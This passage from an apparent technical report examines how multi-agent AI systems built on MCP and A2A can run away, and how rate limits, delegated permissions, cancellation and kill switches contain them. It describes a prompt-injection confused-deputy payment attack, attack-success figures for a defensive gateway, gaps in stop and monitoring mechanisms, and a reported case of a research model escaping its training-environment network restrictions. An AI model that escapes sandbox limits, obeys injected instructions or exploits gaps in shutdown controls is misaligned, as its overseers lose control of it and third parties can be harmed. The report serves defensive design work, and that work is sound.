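A cap can create a backlog if the shops' software saves refused orders and sends them later. Under the cap, the agents generate 50 more orders in each generation than the wholesaler accepts, so after ten minutes about 2,700 are waiting. Even if someone then corrects the agents' instructions so that they generate no new orders, the queue keeps the wholesaler at its limit for another four and a half minutes. The software should therefore discard old orders or check whether the shop still needs them.

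### Fan-out and hop counts

Agents can also multiply work by delegating it. If each agent hands its task to b others, and this happens at each of d levels, the last level has

b^d

tasks. With three helpers per agent and four levels, that is 81 tasks. With ten helpers per agent, it is 10,000. Counting the first task and all the levels in between, the totals are 121 and 11,111. This is the same growth as in a cascade with an R of b, and a depth limit cuts it off after d generations. Because each level is b times as large as the one above, allowing one level fewer removes most of the work.

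Internet routers have enforced a depth limit for decades. Every packet of data sent under the Internet Protocol has a counter, which the sender's computer sets to a number such as 64. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one. When the counter reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally returns an error message. If two routers wrongly keep sending a packet back and forth, it disappears after at most 64 steps, even though neither router has detected the loop. The counter is called "hop limit" in the current version of the protocol and "time to live" in the older one. An MCP task can also have a "time to live", but that is a period in milliseconds after which the server may discard the task, not a count of how often agents have passed the work on.

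A depth limit for agents could work like the router's counter. The shop's agent would send its order with a counter of 2. The wholesaler's agent could pass the work to an importer's agent with a counter of 1, and the importer's agent could delegate once more with a counter of 0. An agent that receives a 0 could do the work itself but not delegate it. The limit would work only if every agent lowered the counter when it delegated, as routers do when they forward a packet.

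Agents can escape such a limit more easily than packets can, because a router forwards the packet it received, whereas an agent reads one request and writes another. Under A2A, only the receiving agent can create the identifier for a new task. The shop's order and the wholesaler's order to the importer are therefore separate tasks with unrelated identifiers. A message can list related tasks, but this is optional. If the wholesaler's agent treats its order as unrelated to the shop's, the counter resets.

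Internet telephony has had the same problem. Its signalling standard, the Session Initiation Protocol, also uses a hop counter, but some intermediaries end an incoming request and create a new one in its place. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) explains that requests can then loop forever, because every new request gets a fresh counter. Its remedy is for the intermediary to copy the old counter, lowered by one, into the new request. An agent's host could do the same if it kept track of which incoming task each outgoing call belongs to. This is simple when the agent handles one task at a time, but much harder when it saves a note and acts on it the next day.

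The same telephone standard also shows why a depth limit alone may be too weak. A server can forward a call to several places at once, such as a desk phone and a mobile. The standard recommends starting the counter at 70, and if every server forwarded each request to two others, the last level could have 2^70 requests, more than a billion trillion. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks and colleagues, 2008) added a second limit. Each request also carries a maximum number of simultaneous branches, and a server that splits a request divides that number among the copies.

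A budget for agents could follow the same rule. For example, an agent might receive a task with an allowance of 100 calls, keep 10 for itself and give 30 to each of three helpers. The total can't exceed 100 if every agent follows the rule, however the helpers divide their shares. An agent that ignores the rule can still make more calls than it was allotted, so the services at the end of the chain would have to check the allowance before accepting a call.

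Some cascades have no continuous chain of messages in which a counter can be passed along. In the restocking example, each order ends at the wholesaler but affects the price, which prompts new orders with fresh counters. A thousand generations of orders would never exceed a depth limit of 2. Two agents that keep thanking each other can stay under a depth limit in a similar way. Under A2A, an agent must refuse further messages to a completed task, but the sender can open a new task in the same conversation.

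### Retries after a refusal

Limits can themselves cause failures, because software often retries refused requests. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which three layers of software each make up to four attempts, so one request can become 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

Retries also add the most traffic when a service is least able to handle it. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a caller makes up to four attempts. On average, it then makes

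1 + p + p² + p³

attempts per request. That comes to 1.1 when a tenth of attempts fail, 1.9 when half fail and 4 when all of them do. The wholesaler in the restocking example would see this too. Its cap refuses 50 of the 150 orders in each generation. If the shops' software retries each refused order three times within the same ten seconds, the server receives 300 requests for every 100 orders it accepts.

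Language models can add another layer of retries. Under MCP, clients should pass a failed tool's error message to the model so that it can correct its input and call the tool again. This is useful if, for example, a date was in the wrong format. But if a rate limit caused the error, the model may split an order into smaller ones or try a different tool, both of which create more traffic. The software beneath the model may also retry each of these calls, which multiplies the traffic.

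The wording of a refusal can make this better or worse. A2A classes an exceeded rate limit as a system error, like a lost database connection. The server may include a time after which the caller should retry, but it doesn't have to. In one of Chang and McCaffrey's examples, a task fails because of a rate limit, but the reply has the general code for an internal error and mentions the limit only in the accompanying text. A program that reads only the code can't tell a busy service from a broken one. The gateways of API7 and MuleSoft return a clearer code, 429, which is the web's standard code for too many requests.

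Retries can also place the same order twice. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, an MCP client must send the request again under a new identifier. The wholesaler may already have entered the first order, and the second then looks like a new one. A2A agents can use a message's identifier to detect duplicates, but this is optional as well. One solution is for the agent to open a numbered basket before it orders, as in an example in MCP's documentation, and for the wholesaler to accept only one order per basket.

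The usual way to make retries safer is backoff, in which a caller waits longer after each failure, say one second, then two, then four. But if a hundred agents are refused at the same moment and all wait four seconds, they all return at once. Programmers therefore randomize the wait, a technique known as jitter. If each agent waits a random time of up to four seconds, about 25 requests arrive per second. *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) simulated 100 clients competing to update the same record and found that random delays reduced the number of calls by more than half. A2A recommends growing delays for agents that fail to deliver a task update, but it makes no such recommendation for agents that send each other tasks.

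Backoff only postpones requests, and if new work keeps arriving, the postponed requests add to it. A retry budget limits the number of retries. Google's handbook describes a rule that caps retries at 10 per cent of a client's requests. Each layer can then multiply traffic by only about 1.1, and three layers by about 1.3, compared with 64 when each of the three makes four attempts per request. The handbook also recommends retrying at only one layer, with the others passing the error upwards. A company can arrange this within its own software, but not when the layers are agents that belong to different companies, such as a shop, a wholesaler and an importer.

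### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. Suppose the importer's database answers within a second as long as it gets fewer than 100 requests a second. Above that, a queue forms and answers arrive late. Callers give up after one second and retry once, but the database still processes the abandoned requests. It normally handles 80 new requests a second without trouble.

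Then a network fault of a few seconds makes every call fail. The callers retry, so the load doubles to 160 requests a second. When the network recovers, the load is still above the 100 the database can handle, so answers arrive too late, the callers retry, and the load stays at 160. The database is now processing requests that nobody is waiting for. It can recover only if new requests fall below 50 a second, because each one is still sent twice. Once the queue has cleared, it can handle 80 again.

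Bronson and colleagues (2021) named and analysed this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A trigger, such as the network fault, starts a metastable failure, and a feedback loop, such as the retries, sustains it even after the trigger is removed. To end it, operators usually have to restart the system or cut its load sharply. A metastable failure fits the definition of a runaway dynamic, although every component behaves as its programmers intended.

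Such failures are a known cause of large outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) identified 22 cases at 11 organisations from public incident reports, and attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this pattern. Retries were the most common feedback loop. The cases come from ordinary web services, and the organisations chose which incidents to report, so they don't establish how often groups of agents would fail in this way. But agents also retry, through their software and possibly through the model's output.

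A rate limit in the right place can break the loop. Suppose a limiter in front of the database accepts 100 requests a second and immediately refuses the rest, and an operator clears the old queue. When 160 requests arrive in a second, 100 get an answer in time. Fewer callers then need to retry, so the load falls to about 110 a second, then to less than 90, and returns to normal within a few seconds. A limiter that queued the excess requests would not break the loop, because the answers would still arrive after the callers had given up.

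## Permission scopes and delegated authority

Permissions restrict which services an agent can use, while rate limits and budgets cap how much it can do. An agent usually proves its permission with an access token, a string of characters that its software attaches to each request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "orders:write". Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. The harm that a faulty or deceived agent can do depends on the tokens it holds and on which other agents act on its requests.

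### From consent to tool call

MCP relies on OAuth, a web standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Suppose a shop's agent connects to the wholesaler's MCP server for the first time. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange has five steps:

1. The agent's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The refusal should also list the scopes the request needs.
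2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the shopkeeper's browser. Its request names the scopes and the server where it will use the token.
3. The shopkeeper approves, and the client receives a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also sends a secret that only the program that started the exchange has, so a stolen code is useless on its own.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the wholesaler's server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this server.

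A token for the wholesaler's server therefore doesn't work at the bank. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a gateway can also authorise requests based on the tool name in their headers, for example by refusing "place_order" to an agent that should only look up prices.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server program that runs on the same computer as the agent should skip the authorisation steps and take its credentials from the computer's settings.

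The scopes can also be broader than the job requires. If the server's refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope the server has published. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and the user can still decline. But it also lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If the wholesaler makes that mistake, an agent that only needs coffee prices may also get permission to place orders.

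Scopes tend to accumulate. When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should name the missing scope, and the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. The agent keeps the permissions it still needs, but nothing in the procedure removes those it no longer needs. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database under a permission the user granted three hours earlier, with a token that is valid and covers the deletion. The server can send the user a confirmation request through the client, but MCP has no standard way to require the user to log in again before the deletion.

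Token expiry only partly limits this. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived access tokens, though MCP doesn't specify a lifetime. A client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July release explains how to request a refresh token for long jobs. A short lifetime reduces the damage from a stolen access token but has little effect on a faulty agent that can renew its own.

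### What A2A requires and leaves open

An agent that uses A2A can ask callers for OAuth tokens, API keys or certificates, and its agent card can list the scopes needed for each skill. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from a project that makes identity software for agents, version 1.0 of A2A also requires agents to check the caller's authority for every operation, including requests to read, list or cancel tasks. A caller therefore can't see a task just by knowing its identifier. Each agent still sets its own rules about who may do what.

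Those rules are hard to enforce from outside the agent. An A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants to use, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. A gateway that blocks "place_order" in MCP traffic has no equivalent name to match in A2A traffic.

The caller also needs to know it has reached the right agent. An attacker could copy the wholesaler's agent card and change only the address to receive its orders. A2A 1.0 therefore specifies how to sign a card. As Ghumare describes it, the publisher puts the card into a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same text, and signs that text with a private key. The caller rebuilds the text and checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the address.

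Signing is optional, and a valid signature proves only that the key's holder published the card. An attacker can sign its own card, so the caller still has to verify that the key belongs to the wholesaler, and then decide whether to trust the wholesaler with the job.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation it lacks. If the caller is an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task too, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person. The protocol does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. According to AGNTCY, the current draft adds that agents must not treat the pause itself as permission, or assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

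| | MCP, version of 28 July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking authority | Optional; if used, on every request | Required for every operation; each agent sets the rules |
| Stating the scopes needed | Server should list them when it refuses a request | Card can list them for each skill |
| Getting more authority | New token with the added scopes | Task pauses; the meaning of the approval is left open |
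| Passing authority on | Server needs a separate token for each further service | Not defined |

### Passing authority to another agent

Suppose the shop's agent hands the wholesaler's invoice to an accounts agent for payment. The simplest way to authorize the payment is for the shop's agent to share a copy of its own token. The accounts agent can then do everything the shop's agent can, including placing more orders. The service's logs can't be used to tell the two agents apart, and revoking the token stops both.

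MCP forbids a similar shortcut, in which a server forwards the token it received from a client to another company's service. The server must get its own token from that service, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Forwarding would let calls avoid rate limits that depend on knowing who the caller is. The ban is relevant to many servers, since *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 68 per cent of a group of 119 also held access to users' accounts with other services. But it applies to MCP servers, so it doesn't prevent the shop's agent from putting its token in an A2A message. Ghumare warns that every agent along the chain could read such a token, and recommends delivering credentials over a separate channel.

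A safer method gives the accounts agent a new token with fewer permissions and an earlier expiry. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines the narrowing as an intersection:

new permissions = permissions of the delegating agent ∩ permissions the receiving agent's role allows

If the shop's agent may read stock, place orders and pay invoices, and the accounts agent's role allows it to pay invoices and read bank statements, the new token covers only paying invoices. But it carries all the prohibitions of both agents, so prohibitions can only accumulate along the chain.

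Under this rule, the first agent in a chain must hold every permission that any later agent will need, because it can't pass on permissions it lacks. Narrowing permissions therefore protects against faults in later agents much better than against a fault in the first.

Two OAuth extensions can express parts of this. With Token Exchange, an agent exchanges its token for a new one that records the chain of agents acting for the user. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe a permission in more detail than a scope name can. Muruaga points out that neither requires the infrastructure to calculate a narrower permission at each step. An agent can request a narrower token, but it can also pass on all of its permissions.

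Newer designs require each delegation to narrow the permissions. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the token it creates, and the verifier follows the signatures back to the original grant. At every step, it checks that the new token is narrower than the one before and that nobody has revoked either. *InterSAGE* (2026) lists several other proposed formats, and neither MCP nor A2A requires any of them. AGNTCY has published an example of a single-task token, though its own software doesn't issue such tokens yet. The token lists the person who approved it, two agents in the chain, the task's identifier, one permitted action on one service, and an expiry time.

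### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority on their behalf. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user has an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains hidden text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its job was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the bank's system accepts the payment. The system can identify the finance agent, but it has no record that the request came from a stranger's email.

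Reid and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how language models are trained. Models generally don't question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it, so the receiving agent treats the request as approved. Better training may reduce this but has not eliminated it. Muruaga cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which all thirteen leading models obeyed hidden instructions, at rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Narrower delegation would have stopped the payment whatever the model's output, because permission to read invoices doesn't include paying them.

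Consent pages can produce a confused deputy too. Some MCP servers act as intermediaries to another company's service and use a single identity there for all their clients. When a user first approves access, the other company stores a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a client with the intermediary and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the other company finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The one-time code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. To prevent this, MCP requires such intermediaries to get the user's consent separately for each client.

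### Counting what a faulty agent can reach

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists helper agents with more authority than their task requires as a separate threat, because an attacker who takes over such an agent gains all of that authority. One can estimate the possible damage by drawing a graph with arrows from each agent to the services it can use and the agents that act on its requests. A faulty agent could affect any service or agent that can be reached from it by following one or more arrows.

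Here is an invented shop with three agents:

```
stock agent ----> stock database, customer records, email
     |
     v
orders agent ---> wholesaler's order system
     |
     v
accounts agent -> bank account, customer records, email
```

A faulty stock agent can affect all five services. It can use three directly and affect the wholesaler's system and the bank account through the other two agents.

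| Change | Services within reach | Other agents within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Stock agent keeps only the stock database | 5 | 2 |
| Accounts agent also refuses requests from the orders agent | 2 | 1 |

Removing two of the stock agent's three permissions doesn't change the number of permissions it can reach, because the accounts agent has the same two and still receives the stock agent's requests through the orders agent. The number falls only if the shop also cuts the link between the orders agent and the accounts agent.

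Cutting the link would prevent the orders agent from getting invoices paid. Narrowed delegation would instead let it pass on permission to pay only this wholesaler. Three services, including the bank account, would still be within reach, but a fault in the stock agent could no longer cause a payment to anyone else.

These counts describe the worst case, in which every agent does whatever another agent requests. They also weight every service equally, although deleting customer records is worse than reading a stock level. Muruaga proves that reach cannot grow along a chain if each agent's permissions are a subset of the previous agent's and each agent inherits what the chain has already used up. The invented shop breaks the subset condition because the accounts agent uses permissions that the stock agent never had.

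### How broad permissions are in practice

Studies of deployed MCP servers have measured what the servers can do and how they control access, but have not established how many of the permissions are unnecessary.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 (56 per cent) used network functions and 1,237 (48 per cent) used system resources. Less popular applications often contained a disproportionate share of the riskiest operations. A weather tool needs the network to work, so these figures show how much power the applications have, but not how much of it is excessive.

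Access control is often missing. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the open internet and found that 380 (92 per cent) didn't use OAuth. Some of these required a key or a fixed token, and others may offer only public information. More seriously, a larger group of 640 servers offered 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's machine without a credential. Narrower scopes can't protect a server that never checks for a token. The study covered only servers that anyone can reach, so those inside company networks may be better protected.

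Servers that do use scopes may also grant excess permissions. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, developers add scopes for new features but don't remove those scopes when they retire the features. An attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined permissions of all its tools.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) counts unnecessary permissions in a related kind of software, small cloud programs that run on demand. It describes a task-management application with five such programs, each of which had six database permissions and needed only one. The example is meant to illustrate the problem, so it may not be typical. Unnecessary permissions would be harder to count for agents, because the code of an ordinary program shows which permissions it uses, while an agent's actions depend on the model's output.

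### Harm from permitted actions

Even well-chosen permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can send those files to a stranger without exceeding its scopes. Muruaga designed a gateway that records an agent's actions during a session and blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending an external email after reading a confidential file. It also checks whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start.

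Muruaga first tested the gateway on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of attack | No gateway | Full list of forbidden pairs | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The gateway stopped all the data theft, because theft requires a combination of actions. It stopped far fewer of the other attacks, many of which consist of a single action that the agent is allowed to take. Protection against theft also depends on the list being complete. When one pair was missing, two in five attempted thefts succeeded (last column).

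Another test assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. In 609 runs, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The gateway reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and that of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same kind of action as the user's task. For example, a false calendar entry looks legitimate when the task is to schedule a meeting.

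In a separate test with attacks present, the protection reduced the rate at which agents completed the user's task by 8.6 percentage points when a person could approve certain blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. These results also come from the designer's own tests. An attack split across two sessions gets through because the gateway's records cover only one session.

The restocking example is even harder for this method. Every order in the cascade passes every check, because each action is a permitted order, so no forbidden pair exists, and the orders come from a hundred agents with different owners and separate sessions.

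### Payment mandates

Permissions can be more specific than "may place orders". A payment mandate is a statement signed by the user that authorises payments within set limits. A shopkeeper might sign a mandate allowing an agent to pay one wholesaler up to 1,000 dollars for coffee, at no more than 45 dollars a case, until Friday. The seller or the bank can check the limits without trusting the agent, and any change to the text invalidates the signature.

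Limits on amounts, payees and dates are easy to enforce because a service can compare them with the request. They would stop many of the single harmful actions that the gateway let through, such as a payment to a stranger. A limit on total spending works like the budgets described earlier. A purpose is much harder to check because, as AGNTCY notes, the objective a user gives an agent is free text, which no service can compare with a request. Muruaga's gateway replaces the purpose with a list of permitted actions and resources, which is how the false calendar entries got through.

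A price ceiling could stop the restocking cascade. Suppose coffee starts at 40 dollars a case, each order raises the price by one cent, and every mandate has a ceiling of 45 dollars. With R at 1.5, the price reaches the ceiling after 500 orders, about 80 seconds into the cascade, and further orders are invalid. If the shopkeepers set the ceiling at 60 dollars to avoid missing deliveries, the agents can place 2,000 orders before reaching it.

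The timing of the check also matters. If the bank checks the mandate only after the wholesaler accepts an order, that order has already raised the price and prompted others. Ghumare describes the payment authorisation that Google Cloud and PayPal are developing as a layer beside A2A, so an A2A message could start an order before anyone checks a mandate. A mandate also contains no information about what the other ninety-nine shops are buying, so the ceiling works here only because the wholesaler's price reflects all their orders.

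## Cancelling tasks and halting agents

Limits and permissions apply before a request takes effect. Once a harmful task is running, someone has to stop it, either by sending a cancellation or by cutting off something the agent needs, such as its model, credentials or network connection. Cancellation in both MCP and A2A is cooperative, so a request to stop works only if the receiving software acts on it.

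### Cancelling a request in MCP

How a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client cancels a request depends on its connection to the server. Over the web, the client closes the stream it opened for the response. *Cancellation*, part of the July 2026 MCP specification, requires the server to treat any such disconnection as a cancellation. If the server is a program on the same computer, there is no separate stream to close, so the client sends a notice with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason.

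A server that receives a cancellation notice should stop processing the request and send no answer. It may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or can't cancel it. The server's programmers decide which requests can't be cancelled. Because the server doesn't confirm the notice, the client can't tell from the lack of a reply whether the work has stopped.

A cancellation can also arrive after the server has acted on the request. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order for twenty cases of coffee just after the wholesaler's server has entered it. The client should ignore any answer that arrives after it has cancelled, so it discards the confirmation. The wholesaler then ships the coffee, but the shop's agent has no record that the order went through. To avoid this, the shop's software would have to look up the order after every cancellation.

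Clients should also set a time limit for each request and cancel any request that exceeds it. They may restart the timer when the server reports progress, but should keep an overall maximum so that a faulty server can't hold a request open indefinitely. This timeout is the closest thing to an automatic halt in MCP's cancellation rules, but it ends only one request, and the agent can immediately make another.

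If an operator shuts down an agent's host, its web connections close, and the rule about disconnections requires servers to treat every request it was waiting for as cancelled. This no longer works once a server has turned a request into a task, because the server has already answered the request with a task identifier. There is then no open connection to close, and the task continues without the agent that asked for it.

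### Cancelling a task

To cancel a task, an MCP client sends a "tasks/cancel" request with the task's identifier. Chang and McCaffrey require the server to acknowledge the request but do not require it to stop the work. The task can remain "working" after the acknowledgement and can still end as completed.

In the November 2025 version, the server's reply to a cancellation request included the task's state after the attempt. Chang and McCaffrey removed this because a separate program often decides later whether to stop, so the reply would add nothing to an ordinary check on the task. The client now has to make that check to find out whether the cancellation worked. But it may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, after which it can no longer check.

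A2A's equivalent, CancelTask, returns the updated task or an error. According to the A2A specification, cancellation may fail because the task has already completed or failed, or because the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. A caller that loses its connection to a running task can open a new stream of updates, so losing the connection doesn't cancel the task.

| | MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
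|---|---|---|---|
| How to cancel | Close the stream or send a notice | "tasks/cancel" | CancelTask |
| Reply | None | Empty acknowledgement | Updated task or an error |
| Guarantee that work stops | None | None | None |
| Effect of a lost web connection | Cancels the request | None | None |

### Finding everything that needs to stop

An operator who wants to stop all of an agent's work first needs to know what is running. MCP used to have a method for listing tasks, "tasks/list", but Chang and McCaffrey dropped it for security reasons. Many servers have no reliable way to tell which tasks belong to which caller, so a list could accidentally show one customer's tasks to another. Sessions could have grouped the tasks, but the July release removed sessions as well.

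The client therefore has to keep the identifiers itself, and it should save them to permanent storage so that it can find its tasks after a crash. If it hasn't, the shopkeeper can't find or cancel the tasks through the protocol, because the identifiers are deliberately hard to guess. Only the company that runs the server can still stop them.

A gateway could rebuild part of the list. An MCP client must put a task's identifier in a header when it checks on the task over the web, so a gateway can collect those identifiers. It would miss tasks whose clients have crashed, and outside help is most useful for those tasks. The gateway would also need credentials to cancel tasks, since servers must check the caller's authority for every request about a task.

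A2A still lets a caller list all the tasks it is allowed to see on an agent and filter them by state or conversation. Each page of results holds at most 100 tasks, and CancelTask takes one identifier at a time. A shop with 250 running tasks at the wholesaler would need three requests to list them and 250 to cancel them. It would then have to check the list again, in case its agent had started more in the meantime, and repeat the procedure with every other supplier.

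### Cancellation along a chain

Neither MCP's cancellation rules nor A2A's definition of CancelTask requires an agent to pass a cancellation on. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has delegated part of the shop's order to an importer's agent. When the shop cancels, the wholesaler's agent marks its task as cancelled and reports this to the shop's agent, but the importer's agent is still buying coffee. The shop has no identifier for the importer's task and probably no authority to cancel it.

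*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives an invented military example of the same failure. An operator finds bad data and suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent that the system had delegated work to keeps changing shipments through another service.

The wholesaler's software could forward the cancellation if it kept a record of which outgoing tasks belong to which incoming one. A depth counter needs the same record. Ordinary code can forward a cancellation without calling the model, so the cancellation can usually travel faster than the work it is meant to stop. But every agent along the chain has to forward it. With three helpers per agent and four levels, as in the earlier example, the last level has 81 tasks. If each agent forwards a cancellation 90 per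 cent of the time, the chance that it reaches a given task on the last level is 0.9^4, or 66 per cent. On average, about 28 of the 81 tasks continue.

With an expiry time, agents don't have to forward a stop command. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, recommends giving an agent a credential that expires at a fixed time and making every delegated task inherit the same limits. When the credential expires, every agent in the chain loses its authority, even those that can't be reached. The "time to live" of an MCP task isn't a substitute, because it doesn't require the server to stop the work, and the server can set it to unlimited.

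### Cutting off what the agent needs

An operator can also stop an agent without its cooperation by cutting off the running process, model output, valid credentials or network connection that its loop needs. Cutting off any one of these leaves something else running.

| What the operator cuts off | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The loop, and MCP requests open over the web | Tasks at other companies, other copies of the agent |
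| Access to the model | New decisions | Scripts and actions already started |
| Credentials | New requests to services that detect the change | Work that services have already accepted |
| Network connection | Traffic on that connection | Work on the same machine, tasks elsewhere |

Shutting down an agent's process is the most direct method, but other software may restart it. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* describes a commercial product that therefore lets an administrator stop an agent at a gateway, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines, and cut its access to the company network. The product cannot yet end the process on the machine itself, but CrowdStrike plans to add this. These are the seller's claims, and the product covers only agents inside the customer's own company.

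Revoking an agent's credentials works wherever the agent runs, because the services themselves refuse it access. Revocation can target a single agent only if each agent has its own identity. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes several security specialists who recommend separate identities, since an operator can then revoke one agent's access without locking out the employee who launched it. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last ten minutes, the restocking cascade could run for another sixty generations after the revocation.

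Companies are often slow to revoke exposed credentials. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of the valid passwords, keys and tokens that the security company GitGuardian found exposed in 2022 still worked in January 2026. As the title suggests, a company may hesitate because it doesn't know which of its programs depend on a credential. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem. Its figure covers credentials of all kinds, but the same uncertainty would arise if several agents shared a token.

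### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public example of cutting off the model is Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026. It followed an incident in September, when one of OpenAI's research models got around the internet restrictions on its training environment. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as intended. OpenAI said this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

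OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks all research jobs that use a model and can stop their output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A research job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) and gives it an identifier.
2. The job attaches the identifier to every request for model output.
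3. Before answering, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped.
5. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because they share a few uniform code paths, while research code is scattered across many teams and changes often. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's code. It also applies to every model and engine under the same identifier, so one order can halt a whole group of agents. MCP and A2A have no equivalent.

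If a cancellation message is lost, the work continues, but if Control Room fails, the engines deny all requests until it recovers, a design known as fail-closed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule first applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The drawback is that a fault in one service can interrupt a great deal of harmless research.

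A stop takes at most 35 seconds from the moment Control Room receives the order. The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time to detect a problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the system and how often an alarm was false.

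In the September case, a faster switch would have helped only after someone or something had given the order to stop. Other organisations also take much longer than 35 seconds. When the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited in PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, only 11 per cent said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, while 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action and 24 per cent only log it.

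Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not the agents that customers run on its commercial models. For those, OpenAI has separate tools that can take down a model deployment. Taking down a deployment could affect many customers who have nothing to do with the problem.

### The restocking example with a delayed stop

Suppose all hundred shops' agents get their models through a switch like Control Room, and a stop takes the full 35 seconds. With R at 1.5 and ten seconds to a generation, the delay lasts 3.5 generations, and the rate of ordering grows by a factor of

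1.5^3.5 ≈ 4.1.

The timing of the instruction to stop changes the number of extra orders but not the factor. The table compares the cascade without limits to one in which the wholesaler caps each agent at 6 orders a minute.

| Order to stop given after | Orders so far, no cap | Total 35 seconds later | Orders so far, with cap | Total 35 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 322 | 1,133 | 308 | 608 |
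| 2 minutes | 3,872 | about 13,100 | 908 | 1,208 |

If an employee tells the agents to stop after two minutes, about 70 per cent of all orders come in the 35 seconds that follow. With the rate limit, the same 35-second delay adds only 300 orders. The limit can't end the cascade, but it greatly reduces the number of orders that come in during a slow stop.

Assuming a single switch is optimistic, because the shops have different owners and may use models from several companies. A real attempt might stop only some of the agents, but that can be enough. If all the agents react to the price equally, R is proportional to the number still running, so stopping 34 of the hundred lowers R from 1.5 to 0.99 and the cascade begins to shrink. The next table shows how many more orders follow if some of the agents stop immediately after the first minute, when the latest generation has 114 orders.

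| Agents stopped | R among the rest | Further orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Growth continues |
| 34 | 0.99 | about 11,300 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 342 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

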